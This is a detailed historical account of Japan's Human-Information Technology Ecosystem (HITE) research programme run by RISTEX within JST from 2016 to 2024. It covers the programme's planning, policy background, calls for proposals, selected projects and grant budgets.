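# Japan's Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) programme: its founding, design and place within RISTEX

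## JST, RISTEX and the programme in outline

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) was a Japanese public research programme on how people and society can live with artificial intelligence (AI) and other information technology. The Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), a centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), launched it on 28 April 2016 and closed it on 31 March 2024. Jiro Kokuryo, a professor at Keio University's Faculty of Policy Management, led it throughout. In a final activity report, RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料* (2023), Kokuryo counted 24 research projects and 10 feasibility studies (short grants for preparing a full proposal). Topics ranged from responsibility for accidents involving autonomous machines to the effect of AI on unpaid housework. HITE's declared aim was *najimi* (an everyday Japanese word for a settled,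 familiar fit) between people and information technology.

### JST and its centre for social technology

JST is a national research funder under the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT). RISTEX is part of JST's strategic basic research programme, in which the state sets goals and JST assembles temporary groups of researchers to pursue them. JST's slides for applicants, *戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST・さきがけ）* (2016), show the programme in three branches. The largest is a group of schemes for finding new technology, in which CREST funds teams and PRESTO (Sakigake in Japanese) funds individuals. The other two are ALCA, which covers low-carbon technology, and RISTEX, which covers society.

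Judging by HITE, RISTEX is a small branch of JST. HITE's projects and studies together received about 787 million yen in direct research funding over eight years. In 2016, a single CREST team could receive between 150 and 500 million yen over five and a half years.

RISTEX's brochure *Co-Production and Co-Utilization of Knowledge with Society* (2023) traces the centre's origin to the World Conference on Science in Budapest in June 1999. Delegates adopted a declaration that set "science in society and science for society" beside the older purpose of producing knowledge. In April 2000 Japan's Science and Technology Agency, a former government body separate from JST, convened a study group to work out what this might mean in practice. Hiroyuki Yoshikawa, then president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. In its December 2000 report, the group recommended that Japan pursue technology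 aimed at social problems, technology that needs both the natural sciences and the humanities, and technology for which the market works poorly.

Its paper also supplied the definition of "social technology" (*shakai gijutsu*) that RISTEX still used in 2023. Social technology combines knowledge from several fields of the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities to build new social systems. It takes society itself as its object and is meant to solve existing or expected problems. Both parts of the definition reappear in *人と情報のエコシステム* (2016), the slides JST used to introduce HITE to AI researchers that June. RISTEX uses "technology" broadly, counting methods, models and proposals for legal reform among the results it wants from a project. The inclusion of expected problems is important for HITE because much of the harm it set out to study in 2016 had not yet happened.

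RISTEX began in July 2001 as the Science and Technology for Society Research System, a partnership between the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute and JST's predecessor, the Japan Science and Technology Corporation. It did its own research and also gave grants. It became RISTEX in 2005, and a reform in fiscal 2006 made it solely a funder. The reform also put more weight on surveying social problems before choosing a theme, and on working with local governments, companies, charities and residents. In January 2023 RISTEX was running six areas and programmes, including HITE.

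### How an R&D area runs

RISTEX runs its programmes as R&D areas (called "R&D Focus Areas" in its English publications). Each has a theme, a fixed term and one outside expert, the area supervisor, who selects projects through open calls. Preparing an area normally takes about a year. RISTEX staff survey social problems, hold workshops with specialists to narrow the choice, interview people close to the chosen problem, and present a draft at a public forum. HITE went through these stages starting in January 2015.

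Formal approval then passes through three bodies:

1. MEXT notifies JST of its policy for the year's new research.
2. RISTEX's directors carry out a "prior evaluation" of the proposed area and its proposed supervisor.
3. JST's board approves the area.

JST's rules set the criteria for the directors' assessment, and RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価報告書* (2024), the final evaluation of HITE, includes extracts from them. Under the 2023 version, an area must fit the purpose of social technology and have concrete, clear goals. The directors must also weigh society's need for the work, the urgency and solvability of the problem, and the demands of government policy. A supervisor needs foresight and insight in the field, and the experience and ability to manage research.

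For HITE the three steps fell on 11, 12 and 25 April 2016. The directors had only one day to consider the ministry's policy, but they probably did not need longer. A preparatory group was already working on the guidelines for applicants on 3 March, according to the meeting log in RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料*, the annex to HITE's interim report. The April approvals therefore seem to have confirmed a plan that was largely complete.

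Once an area opens, the supervisor recruits advisers from universities, business, government and civil society. HITE had nine advisers at its close, including a director of the Japan Consumers' Association and a research director from the Mitsubishi Research Institute. It also had a deputy supervisor, Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo. The supervisor and advisers choose the projects together. In HITE's first year, they screened the proposals on paper, interviewed a shortlist, and then met the provisional winners to settle what was expected of them, all within about five weeks.

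A RISTEX project generally lasts three years, and five at most. RISTEX therefore issues calls for proposals in each of the first three years of a standard six-year area, so that projects from the third call finish when the area does. Applicants whose ideas are promising but not ready can receive a feasibility study of about six months and apply again the following year.

After the grants are awarded, the supervisor, advisers and RISTEX staff meet roughly once a month, visit projects on site, and bring all the teams together once a year for a residential meeting. RISTEX wants each project to end with a "solution prototype", meaning a method or model with an account of the conditions it needs and how to train its users. The area's managers are then supposed to combine the prototypes into something more general and, where they can, into proposals for changing law or policy.

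JST's rules require a midway evaluation, about three to four years in, for any area that runs longer than five years, and a final one shortly before or after the area closes. A single committee of outside experts conducts both. At the midway point, the committee assesses progress and prospects so that RISTEX can shift money or support. At the end, it judges whether the area reached its goals and how well its managers ran it.

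### Two starting points: a problem or a technology

Much of HITE's subject matter is known as ELSI, the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises. In a HITE feasibility study, Kazuya Matsuura, then a lecturer at Shumei University, examined a typical example, the question of who is responsible when an AI system's decision harms someone. Responsibility might lie with the developer, the user or the system itself, or it might be a mistake to look for a responsible party at all. Engineering alone cannot settle this question, and courts, insurers and manufacturers need an answer. RISTEX attributes the growing need for such work to the speed of technical change, because regulation lags behind and new technology can require values and habits that people do not have. The government's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which set research policy from 2016, had called for a response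 to these issues.

RISTEX's purpose is to solve social problems, and it has had to accommodate ELSI work, which fits awkwardly with that purpose. In their interim report, RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料* (2018), HITE's managers divided the centre's areas into two types. A problem-solving area starts from a known social problem and develops a remedy. A socialisation-of-technology area starts from a technology and asks what problems it may bring to society. Judging by their titles, two past programmes on RISTEX's list are likely examples: "Protecting Children from Crime" (fiscal 2007 to 2012) of the first type, and "Brain-Science and Society" (fiscal 2001 to 2009) of the second. HITE's managers placed their own programme with the socialisation areas.

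The difference is one of degree. The managers reproduced a map from a RISTEX policy paper of November 2013 that places the centre's areas on a range from building bridges between science and society to solving the concrete problems of particular communities. But the difference has practical consequences. People who already suffer from a problem are easy to find and usually willing to help. When the problem still lies ahead, the managers pointed out, the people it will affect may not know that they have a stake in it, and the programme has to find and persuade them. Evaluation is also harder, because early work on a future problem gives evaluators much less to measure than a remedy for an existing one, where they can compare conditions before and after.

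### Fiscal years and the documentary record

Japanese public bodies use a fiscal year that runs from 1 April to 31 March and is named after the calendar year in which it begins, so fiscal 2023 ended on 31 March 2024. This explains most of the disagreement in print about when HITE finished. Three sources give the end date differently, but all are correct: RISTEX's list of programmes gives "FY2016-2023", Kokuryo's final report gives 2016 to 2024, and the programme's official web page, RISTEX's *About HITE R&D Focus Area*, gives the exact day. Similarly, projects from the fiscal 2019 call began work in January 2020, which was still in fiscal 2019.

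In 2018 HITE's managers gave its planned end as 2022, which was correct for a standard six-year area, but RISTEX later extended the programme by two years.

Most of the documents on HITE come from JST or from the people who ran the programme. The main records of the planning stage are the launch slides of June 2016 and MEXT's notice of April 2016, which is reprinted in the annex to the interim report. The programme's managers wrote the interim report in December 2018, and Kokuryo's final report followed in December 2023. Together, these documents cover the calls, the selection of projects and every grant.

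The two reports are good evidence for names, dates and sums. The 34 individual grants in Kokuryo's report, for example, add up exactly to the stated total. But the reports are not independent of each other. Both contain a passage that dates the MEXT notice to April 2015, although the notice itself and other pages of the same reports give the year as 2016. The later report evidently reuses text from the earlier one, including this mistake, so where the two agree they often count as only one source.

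Two surveys recorded participants' views. RISTEX commissioned *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価のための調査分析* (2018), which used questionnaires to survey HITE's advisers and grantees in preparation for the midway evaluation. A second questionnaire went to all 24 projects in October and November 2023, and 16 replied. Grantees know better than anyone whether their research would have gone ahead without the money, but they also have reasons to speak well of a funder, and the eight projects that did not reply may have been less satisfied. Neither survey is much help in judging HITE's effect beyond its own participants.

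The evaluation committee wrote both RISTEX's interim evaluation and the final one of April 2024. Eight people signed the final evaluation, with Takayuki Hayashi of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies as chair. They included professors, a journalist and the head of a medical clinic, and according to RISTEX none had an interest in HITE. The members were outsiders, but RISTEX had set up the committee in February 2015, and JST's rules governed its work. RISTEX's stated policy at the time was to evaluate itself thoroughly enough that a simplified external evaluation would do.

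The committee's evidence came mostly from HITE's own managers. Its members read Kokuryo's report, heard Kokuryo present it on 18 January 2024, asked questions and discussed the case among themselves. HITE's managers checked the draft for factual errors before publication. This kind of evaluation can catch weak reasoning and gaps in a report, but it is poorly suited to discovering anything the managers left out. The members did publish criticisms of HITE, including that its goals were vague. These criticisms deserve particular attention because they are based on the programme's own account of itself.

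## How the programme was founded: planning records and policy documents, 2015–2016

RISTEX spent fifteen months preparing HITE. Its planning unit began looking for a theme in January 2015, held three workshops with specialists over the following year, and presented a draft to the public in February 2016. The programme was approved and launched in April.

### Workshops and a public forum

The workshops helped settle what the programme would study and who would run it. According to the schedule in RISTEX's slides of June 2016, participants in the first workshop, on 29 June 2015, looked for problems worth researching. On 16 October they revised a draft of the theme and narrowed the list of candidates for supervisor and advisers. On 27 January 2016 they checked the draft again and shortened the list of advisers. RISTEX also used all three meetings to bring in people who might take part in the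 programme, and many of HITE's eventual advisers had attended the planning events. The programme's name came from Arina Tsukada, an editor who later produced its booklets and website.

The public forum took place on 17 February 2016 in a hall near Tokyo Station. RISTEX's schedule for the afternoon listed five speakers: a translator and critic, a roboticist, a copyright lawyer, a philosopher, and a deputy hospital director who had worked on clinical trials of a robotic suit. Kokuryo chaired the panel that followed, which included Shiroyama, later HITE's deputy supervisor, and Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who won one of HITE's first grants that autumn.

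RISTEX published comments from the audience in its slides. One person asked who the "people" in the programme's title were, and suggested starting from the sick, the elderly and other vulnerable groups. Another found it jarring that researchers and engineers did most of the talking while users and ordinary citizens were absent. The list of speakers includes nobody from a consumer or patient organisation. A third said that companies would have to put the results into practice, but might see ethics work as a cost and could not tell how much was enough. This person wanted a guideline, such as a fixed share of profits.

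RISTEX partly addressed the complaint about users. Yasuko Kono, a consumer representative, joined the advisers in May 2016, although the records do not connect her appointment with the forum. RISTEX left it largely to applicants to decide who the "people" were. In its June call for proposals, it wrote that the people concerned would differ between projects and asked each team to identify those its technology might affect.

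### Approval in April 2016

The three approval steps took two weeks, from MEXT's notice on 11 April to the JST board's decision on 25 April, and HITE opened three days later.

The wording of MEXT's notice suggests that the ideas behind the programme came from RISTEX, although formally MEXT set the policy and RISTEX carried it out. In the notice, which RISTEX later reprinted, MEXT justified the programme by observing that people discussed AI, robots and internet-connected devices through many different interpretations, images and metaphors, which left the benefits and risks unclear. The interim report uses almost the same sentence to state the conclusion of RISTEX's own interviews. HITE's managers wrote the report in 2018 and could have copied the notice, but RISTEX had largely completed its plan before the notice appeared, so MEXT more likely took the argument from RISTEX.

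### The interview study

The interviews are the only original research in the planning record. RISTEX's staff brought each interviewee a chart with two axes, one running from optimism to pessimism about a society permeated by AI and the other from a small to a large effect on society. The interviewees drew their expectations on it freehand. The published chart has labels for dates from 2015 to after 2040 and for futures with and without a "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. One label is for a future in which a competitor of Japan reaches the singularity first.

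Most interviewees expected large change but disagreed about whether it would be good. RISTEX attributed the disagreement to the different positions from which people viewed the issue, but did not publish how many held each view.

RISTEX gave the total number of interviewees as 72, but its breakdown adds up to 68: 27 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 19 information scientists, and 22 people from companies and elsewhere. It described the total as *nobe*, which normally means a cumulative count in which the same person can appear more than once. Repeat interviews may explain the difference, though nothing in the records confirms this. The published chart shows the answers of only 33 people.

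RISTEX chose interviewees who it thought would have something to say about AI. Such people are more likely than most to think that AI will matter, so their agreement on large change is weak evidence. Their disagreement is stronger evidence, because a few informed people on each side are enough to show that the question was open. The interviews cannot show how opinion divided among Japanese experts as a whole, let alone the public. In its June call, RISTEX cited a much larger survey with a similar split. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, had surveyed 1,896 experts, of whom 52% were optimistic and 48% pessimistic about robots taking jobs.

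### From disagreement to a search for problems

Because informed people could not agree on whether the effects of AI would be good, RISTEX concluded that nobody had yet established what the problems were. Experts could not do this alone, because what counts as a problem depends partly on people's values. The managers gave the example of privacy, where how much disclosure people accept varies with the service, their generation and their outlook. RISTEX therefore wanted engineers, users, officials and others to discuss a technology while it was still in development and to say what might go wrong. The programme would look for problems, whereas most RISTEX programmes of the time started from a known one.

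In the June call, Kokuryo argued for starting early. Kokuryo wrote that few people gave much weight to privacy in the first years of the internet, and that safeguards built in then would have made it a less difficult problem later. Starting early would also help developers, some of whom had put a great deal of money and work into a technology before ethical objections stopped or restricted its use, though Kokuryo named no case. Kokuryo also thought that unfounded public fear was dangerous, partly because it led engineers to regard any feedback from society as an obstacle.

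The difficulty with this argument is that a technology's effects are hardest to foresee when it is new. JST acknowledged this in its slides for the second call, *人と情報のエコシステム（HITE）* (2017), which include a chart setting the rising cost of dealing with problems against the difficulty of predicting and communicating about them. JST's answer was to start the discussion earlier anyway and to develop better methods for it.

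RISTEX's conclusion probably had sources besides the interviews. In October 2015 Akiko Kaya of RISTEX and Kumi Okuwada of the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy presented a paper on how research results differ between social problems that are already visible and those that are still latent. The launch slides used the same distinction to define HITE's subject as latent problems arising from existing or future technology. RISTEX's staff had therefore been thinking about latent problems during the planning year, and may have been inclined to find them in what the interviewees drew.

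### The AI boom and the Fifth Basic Plan

RISTEX planned HITE during a surge of interest in AI. JST's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 情報科学技術分野（2015年）* (2015), a survey of information science, stated that a third AI boom had definitely arrived, after earlier ones had ended in disappointment. The main cause was deep learning, in which software learns for itself which features of the data matter. The survey still put computer Go at the level of a strong amateur. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional player, and in March 2016 it beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. HITE's preparatory group met twice that month.

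Worry about jobs grew at the same time. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of employment in the United States was at risk from computerisation, and ranked occupations by their exposure. This was an estimate of the jobs that machines might become able to do, not a forecast of unemployment, but HITE's managers remembered it as a shock. They also recalled the Japanese media's attention to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of a singularity in 2045. The Information Processing Society of Japan made this the New Year feature of its journal in 2015, just as RISTEX began planning.

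The Cabinet adopted the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan on 22 January 2016, five days before the third workshop, which was too late to have started HITE but in time to justify it. The plan's central idea was "Society 5.0". The Cabinet Office official 新田 (2017), in *Society 5.0の実現に向けて*, described this as a society in which sensors gather data from the physical world, AI analyses it, and the results guide people and machines. In its notice to JST, MEXT quoted a warning from the plan's first chapter that worldwide networking could overturn social rules and values. The chapter also calls for new rules on matters such as personal data.

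RISTEX relied more directly on another passage, which called for research on ELSI and mentioned responsibility for what AI-equipped robots do and the right to have personal information deleted from networks. It proposed that specialists in the humanities and social sciences join interdisciplinary research, and that the findings inform both regulation and technical development. In its June 2016 slides, RISTEX credited the passage to material for the Fifth Basic Plan, but in the interim report HITE's managers quoted a fuller version and credited it to a September 2015 paper by a MEXT advisory committee, which was looking ahead to the plan. If the later attribution is right, RISTEX had the request before its second workshop and could have designed HITE to meet it.

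### Government bodies before and after the launch

Three ministries were expanding their work on AI at the time: MEXT, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). MEXT's main effort was the AIP project, which combined a new centre at RIKEN, a national research institute, with research grants from JST. In a January 2016 briefing, JST put the new money for fiscal 2016 at 2,600 million yen, more than three times what HITE would award in eight years. In *人工知能技術の俯瞰と先導的AIプロジェクトの紹介*, the JST analyst 茂木 (2016) listed five aims for the RIKEN centre, one of which was to deal with ethical and social issues in a society permeated by AI.

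HITE's documents mention several other government initiatives, mostly without start dates. Only those that existed before 28 April 2016 could have influenced HITE's founding.

| Body | When it began | Position relative to HITE's launch |
|---|---|---|
| RIKEN's AIP centre, which later housed a group on AI in society | April 2016, with funding planned earlier | Just before |
| AI Technology Strategy Council, linking the three ministries | April 2016 | Just before |
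| Cabinet Office advisory board on AI and human society | May 2016 | After |
| MIC's AI Network Society council | October 2016 | After, though MIC had an earlier study group |
| Research on the economic effects of AI at RIETI, METI's research institute | Uncertain; HITE's advisers heard a report on RIETI in December 2016 | Uncertain |
| Cabinet Office council on principles for human-centred AI | 2018 | After |

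MIC began studying the social effects of networked AI earlier than the date of its council suggests. It was already doing so in April 2016, when it received *欧米におけるAIネットワーク化に関連する政策・市場動向* (2016), a survey of policy in Europe and America by the foundation マルチメディア振興センター. But none of the councils in the table can have prompted the programme, because RISTEX had been planning it since January 2015. The managers recalled that the government's activity made the launch smoother for a type of programme that was then unusual at RISTEX.

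HITE's leaders took part in the councils' work. Kokuryo presented the programme to the Cabinet Office advisory board at its second meeting, on 5 July 2016. Shiroyama joined MIC's council and chaired its subcommittee on assessing the effects of AI.

### Foreign models

On 10 October 2015, six days before the second workshop, RISTEX staff presented a paper on research into the social effects of AI and robots. They reported that groups in Europe and America were already trying to think through these effects with experts from many fields while the technology was still new.

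The planning slides give most space to one of these groups, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which volunteers in the Boston area had founded in 2014. Elon Musk gave it 10 million dollars in January 2015. FLI used the money for an open competition and selected 37 projects in five categories: computer science, law and ethics, economics, education and outreach, and policy. RISTEX's planners quoted two of FLI's principles. One was that research should make AI more beneficial to society as well as more capable. The other was that such research has to cross disciplines because it concerns both society and AI.

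HITE looks similar in outline. MEXT's notice also has five themes, and three of them (law and ethics, the economy and employment, and education) correspond closely to FLI's. RISTEX had been running open calls for years, so if it borrowed anything from FLI, it was probably the choice of themes. The scope differed, since FLI funded technical research on AI, whereas HITE's call excluded projects whose aim was to develop AI, robots or connected devices.

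The June 2016 call also mentioned Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which dates from 2005. In the interim report, the managers added the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies. The Partnership's founders announced it in September 2016 and the Leverhulme Centre opened that October, so neither was operating when RISTEX designed HITE.

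### Was there a gap to fill?

In the June 2016 call, RISTEX argued that Japan lacked the occasions, methods and people for the kind of work under way in Britain and America. By December 2018, HITE's managers had made the argument more specific. They wrote that the government's councils produced issues, frameworks and principles, but that these needed continuing research to support them, which no one was funding. RIETI carried out research, but only on economic effects. The managers spoke well of RIKEN's group on AI in society, which was part of an institute that developed AI. This later argument cannot have been the reason for founding HITE, since most of the councils did not exist when the programme was founded.

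The managers' own account shows that "no one" is too strong. They named four earlier Japanese efforts:

- Masahiko Mizutani of Kyoto University led a project from 1998 to 2002 to establish information ethics as a branch of applied ethics.
- Kiyoshi Murata of Meiji University ran one on information ethics in organisations from 2012 to 2016.
- Kojiro Honda of Kanazawa Medical University worked with members of the public towards a charter of robot ethics from 2013 to 2016.
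- JST's own policy centre had been gathering specialists to discuss the ELSI of new forms of computing since 2013.

Money had therefore been available, but not steadily. The list has a ten-year gap after 2002, and two of the projects ended in the year HITE began. This supports the managers' narrower complaint that short grants made it hard to train people in the field. But they offered the list only as examples, so the gap may partly reflect which projects they chose.

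They also left out a closer precedent for what HITE set out to build. KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research, lists a grant to Arisa Ema, from April 2015 to March 2017, for a platform where AI researchers could discuss the effects of their work with scholars from the humanities and social sciences. RISTEX knew of Ema's work, since its planning slides cite one of Ema's papers. But the grant was small. It provided 2.5 million yen in direct costs over two years, less than many of HITE's feasibility studies received for about five months.

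The evidence for a shortage of people is anecdotal but consistent. Akihiko Konagaya, who worked on robots made from biological molecules at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, had seen at a conference in the United States how ELSI research proceeded alongside technical development. He looked for scholars in Japan who would do the same and found none. RISTEX's interviewees suggested some reasons: engineers disliked talking about risk, scholars in the humanities feared that engineers would use them, and no discipline regarded predicting the future as its job. At a JST policy meeting in 2015, one participant recalled that during copyright disputes a decade earlier, sociologists would think about a problem once it arose but would not give guidance beforehand.

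RISTEX collected these remarks while it had a programme to justify, and its report may have left out people who disagreed. The remarks are, however, consistent with the thin record of earlier grants. If the shortage was of continuous support, a fixed-term programme could relieve it only temporarily. HITE's managers recognised this in 2018, when they asked for funding for the same kind of research to continue and to extend to other technologies, such as gene editing.

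## Design, calls, budget and time frame: what the grant records show

In its notice of 11 April 2016, MEXT gave HITE the overall aim of a society in which people and information technology have reached *najimi*. HITE would contribute by identifying the benefits and risks of the technology and feeding them back into technical design and into institutions. MEXT set two tasks in the notice, which RISTEX reprinted in full:

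1. Detect or foresee the changes that information technology may bring, good and bad, put them on the public agenda and devise responses.
2. Examine values, ethics and existing institutions in the light of new technology and policy, and offer a range of options for the direction to take.

MEXT treated the two tasks as parts of a repeating cycle in which people identify a problem, discuss which norms and values apply, and turn their conclusions into proposals. HITE's research had to make this cycle work. Under MEXT's conditions, researchers should notice the possible effects of their own technology early, minority opinions should survive the discussion, and proposals should reach developers and lawmakers quickly. The proposals should also guide industry without slowing it excessively.

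### Najimi and the co-evolution platform

HITE applied the idea of *najimi* to society as a whole, but the idea had a precedent in computing. The guidelines for the first call, JST's *平成28年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発） 提案募集のご案内* (2016), cite a 1998 textbook on information systems in a footnote. In the textbook, Shoji Ura and co-authors wrote that a computer system must have *najimi* with the activities of the organisation around it.

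Beyond this, RISTEX's managers left *najimi* undefined. They asked each applicant to describe a society in which people and technology had reached it, and asked the winners again when their projects ended. They reasoned that people and society change along with technology, and that a fixed picture of the ideal society would build existing laws, norms and assumptions into the research. They wanted projects to question these. In the interim report, they conceded that opinions on this decision might differ.

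JST's selection criteria included whether an applicant's vision was clear and appropriate, but JST gave no standard for what was appropriate. A diagram of the programme's logic gave applicants some keywords, but these changed. In 2016 they included "human-centred" and "humans control". From 2017 the managers used terms such as mindfulness, public-interest capitalism and techno-animism (roughly, treating machines as if they had a spirit). The managers later wrote that the 2016 keywords reflected an assumption that people could control AI. Several projects went on to dispute this assumption, because a system that learns keeps changing after it leaves its developers.

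HITE's own product was the co-evolution platform. JST told applicants that the society HITE aimed for would form only after the programme ended, and only if the platform continued. Kokuryo defined a platform as the tools and arrangements, not necessarily software, that give different people a basis for communicating and so help them work together.

The ideas of "protocol" and "emergence" guided the design. Kokuryo used "protocol" to mean the shared vocabulary and rules of discussion that an engineer, a philosopher and a consumer need before they can argue usefully, and "emergence" to mean that contact between such people would produce unplanned results. Project teams therefore had to work with one another as well as on their own topics.

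By the second call, in 2017, the managers had divided the platform into three components: concepts, community and tools. Concepts, such as an idea of responsibility that fits autonomous machines, would give people common terms. A community of researchers, developers, officials and users would carry on the discussion. Tools, such as methods for forecasting the effects of a technology, would help the community find problems early.

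The managers did not decide at the start what form this would take. Internally, they considered building ELSI research into CREST and PRESTO, JST's schemes for finding new technology. In 2018 they said their goal was either to build a prototype of the platform or to recommend that one was needed.

### The first call and its misunderstandings

JST accepted proposals for the first call from 14 June to 5 August 2016. It offered six themes:

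- the co-evolution platform itself
- law and institutions
- ethics and philosophy
- the economy and employment
- education
- human-centred development of technology

A full project could last up to three years, with a possible fourth for work close to practical use. JST expected to pay each project between a few million and about 10 million yen a year, with a ceiling of about 20 million. Applicants could name two themes. All applicants had to explain in a separate box how their work would help to build the platform. If Kokuryo and the advisers thought a proposal did not contribute to the platform, they rejected it as ineligible without assessing it further.

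Many applicants misunderstood HITE's purpose and proposed to solve a social problem with information technology, whereas the programme was looking for problems that the technology might cause. Some of the advisers were confused too, until Kokuryo explained the purpose during the selection meetings. The mistake was understandable, since JST described RISTEX's mission on the first page of the guidelines as solving concrete problems in society.

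The proposals were also spread unevenly across themes. Of the 67 proposals, including those for feasibility studies, 50 named the platform as a theme, but only 5 named law and 8 named education. The eligibility rule probably explains part of this, since naming the platform was an obvious way to show that a proposal served it. HITE's first awards covered every theme except education.

### The 2017 redesign

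The managers narrowed the second call to the social issues that arise when machines' growing abilities force people to rethink the human role in human-machine systems. They pointed out that machines, a term that included pure software, were increasingly able to learn, decide and even reproduce themselves without direct human involvement. Projects could also examine what autonomy means and whether a machine can be autonomous at all.

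The managers replaced the six themes with five categories, each named after a kind of result. JST presented them in its slides for the second call:

1. Methods for feeding society's demands back into the development of information technology
2. Methods for improving people's understanding of the technology
3. Ways for law and management to keep up with technical progress
4. A community for dialogue between technology and society
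5. Concepts on which such dialogue can rest

The new diagram of the programme's logic also listed the intended users of each kind of result, such as developers and policymakers. The managers had discussed the programme with RISTEX's evaluation committee in December 2016 and used its comments in the redesign.

They reported that proposals fitted HITE's purpose better from then on. The selection figures are consistent with this. The number of proposals for full projects hardly changed, but the selectors interviewed 19 applicants in 2017, up from 10 the year before. They may simply have decided to interview more people, but better proposals are the more likely reason.

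The managers also used the categories to see what was missing. Only about 11% of the 2017 proposals fell under the community for dialogue, and HITE funded none of them. Kokuryo therefore asked for such proposals in the third call, and the category became the most popular. The winner was a team under Masahiko Shoji of the International University of Japan, which planned to turn researchers' discussions into websites, manga and animation. Its members included Arina Tsukada, the editor of HITE's booklets. The managers wrote that they chose the project because the booklets had already brought HITE's teams together. In this case, the open call let them expand work they were already funding.

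### How feasibility studies joined two teams

The managers used feasibility studies to change projects as well as to prepare them. Their main example concerns Akihiko Konagaya's work on molecular robots, which are machines built from biological molecules. His team, mainly engineers, worried that people might one day turn the robots into weapons and that robots inside the human body might not be safe. They applied to HITE to meet scholars who would study these questions with them.

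Ryuma Shineha of Seijo University applied separately in 2016. Shineha's team studied the relationship between science and society, and its members had worked on genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. They wanted to build an online system, NutShell, where specialists and others would identify the issues a new technology raised while it was still in development. The managers were concerned that the team had few contacts among information technologists.

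Both teams received funding for feasibility studies that ran from November 2016 to March 2017, with 2.1 million yen for Konagaya and 3.3 million for Shineha. HITE then arranged a meeting between the two teams and the advisers responsible for their studies. Shineha's team agreed to use molecular robots as a test case, and in 2017 the teams submitted linked proposals. HITE funded both, with 26.5 million yen for Konagaya and 29.4 million for Shineha. The teams planned to collect opinions through Shineha's system, draft guidelines for molecular robotics, discuss the draft in public and repeat the process. RISTEX's final activity report records that the researchers produced guidelines for their own field.

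This account comes from the managers, who had an interest in showing that their methods worked. But the grant records support its outline, since the two later projects shared a subject and the two earlier studies did not. The managers intervened in a similar way with Kazuya Matsuura's study of responsibility. Most of the team were humanities scholars, so the managers asked Matsuura to add AI researchers. Matsuura did so and won a full project in 2017.

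### Applications and awards

HITE made four calls and awarded 24 full projects from 190 applications, a rate of about 13%.

| Fiscal year of call | Applications for full projects | Interviews | Awards | Award rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 10 | 5 | 9.3% |
| 2017 | 55 | 19 | 6 | 10.9% |
| 2018 | 50 | 17 | 7 | 14.0% |
| 2019 (with Britain) | 31 | 29 | 6 | 19.4% |

In 2016, HITE received 13 applications for feasibility studies and awarded 6 studies. In 2017, it received 11 and awarded 4, and it offered none after that. Only two of the 24 applicants for a study got one. The other eight studies, four in each year, went to applicants who had proposed full projects, so dividing awards by applications (46% in 2016 and 36% in 2017) overstates the success rate. Applicants for full projects did better, as 11 of the 109 in those two years won a project and another 8 received a study. Five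 of the ten studies later led to full projects.

Universities submitted 159 of the 183 proposals in the first three calls, although companies, charities and local governments could also apply. HITE aimed for a platform that included business, officials and the public, but it had to reach them mostly through academics.

### The money

In December 2018, after three calls, the managers planned to award 622.5 million yen in direct costs. Five years later, Kokuryo gave the total as 787.5 million. The six projects from the 2019 call account for 144.6 million of the 165 million increase. The other 20.3 million went to four of the seven projects from the 2018 call. Shoji's project received more than half of this, 10.9 million yen, and ran two years longer than planned.

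| Grants | Number | Direct costs (million yen) | Average (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full projects, 2016 call | 5 | 152.2 | 30.4 |
| Full projects, 2017 call | 6 | 209.5 | 34.9 |
| Full projects, 2018 call | 7 | 255.1 | 36.4 |
| Full projects, 2019 call | 6 | 144.6 | 24.1 |
| Feasibility studies | 10 | 26.0 | 2.6 |
| Total | 34 | 787.5 | |

The 24 full projects received an average of about 31.7 million yen each. Most of those from the first three calls ran for about three and a half years, so they received roughly 10 million yen a year, as JST had indicated in 2016. The largest grant, 67 million yen, went to Isamu Yamamoto of Keio University for research on how new technology affects the labour market, including repeated surveys of workers across Japan. It came to about 19 million yen a year, just under the ceiling. The smallest, 15.9 million yen, went to Takayuki Suzuki of the University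 of Tokyo for work on the philosophy of AI.

The figures are probably sums awarded rather than spent. For all 11 projects from the 2016 and 2017 calls, the interim and final reports give identical amounts to the nearest thousand yen, although in December 2018 these projects still had more than a year to run. Actual spending is unlikely to have matched the plan so closely.

The total also leaves out several costs. JST paid host institutions up to 30% on top of direct costs for overheads, which could have added as much as 236 million yen and brought the total to just over 1 billion yen. The costs of HITE's own activities, including its booklets, symposia and annual residential meetings, are also missing. So are the costs of its work with other JST programmes, such as a project on linking brains with AI, which the two sides funded equally. The figures for the 2019 projects cover only the Japanese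 teams, and Kokuryo's report does not give the British contribution.

The direct costs average a little under 100 million yen a year over eight years. The grant records do not include RISTEX's annual budget, so they do not show what share of it went to HITE.

### The British-Japanese call and the two extra years

JST planned to run HITE from fiscal 2016 to the end of fiscal 2021, in March 2022, and to make the 2018 call the last. The programme lasted longer because RISTEX decided to hold a fourth call jointly with Britain.

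The preparations began on 27 September 2018, when JST and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder of social science, held a workshop at JST's Tokyo headquarters. Seven researchers from Britain and ten from Japan gave five-minute talks and then looked for topics that a joint call might cover. Kokuryo argued that comparing the two countries would be useful because both were democracies that valued human rights and freedom but had different histories and cultures. Kokuryo also hoped to interest the British side in *najimi*, a Japanese way of thinking about people and technology as partners rather than opponents. In the English version of the 2019 call, *najimi* became "a familiar relationship between information technology and humanity".

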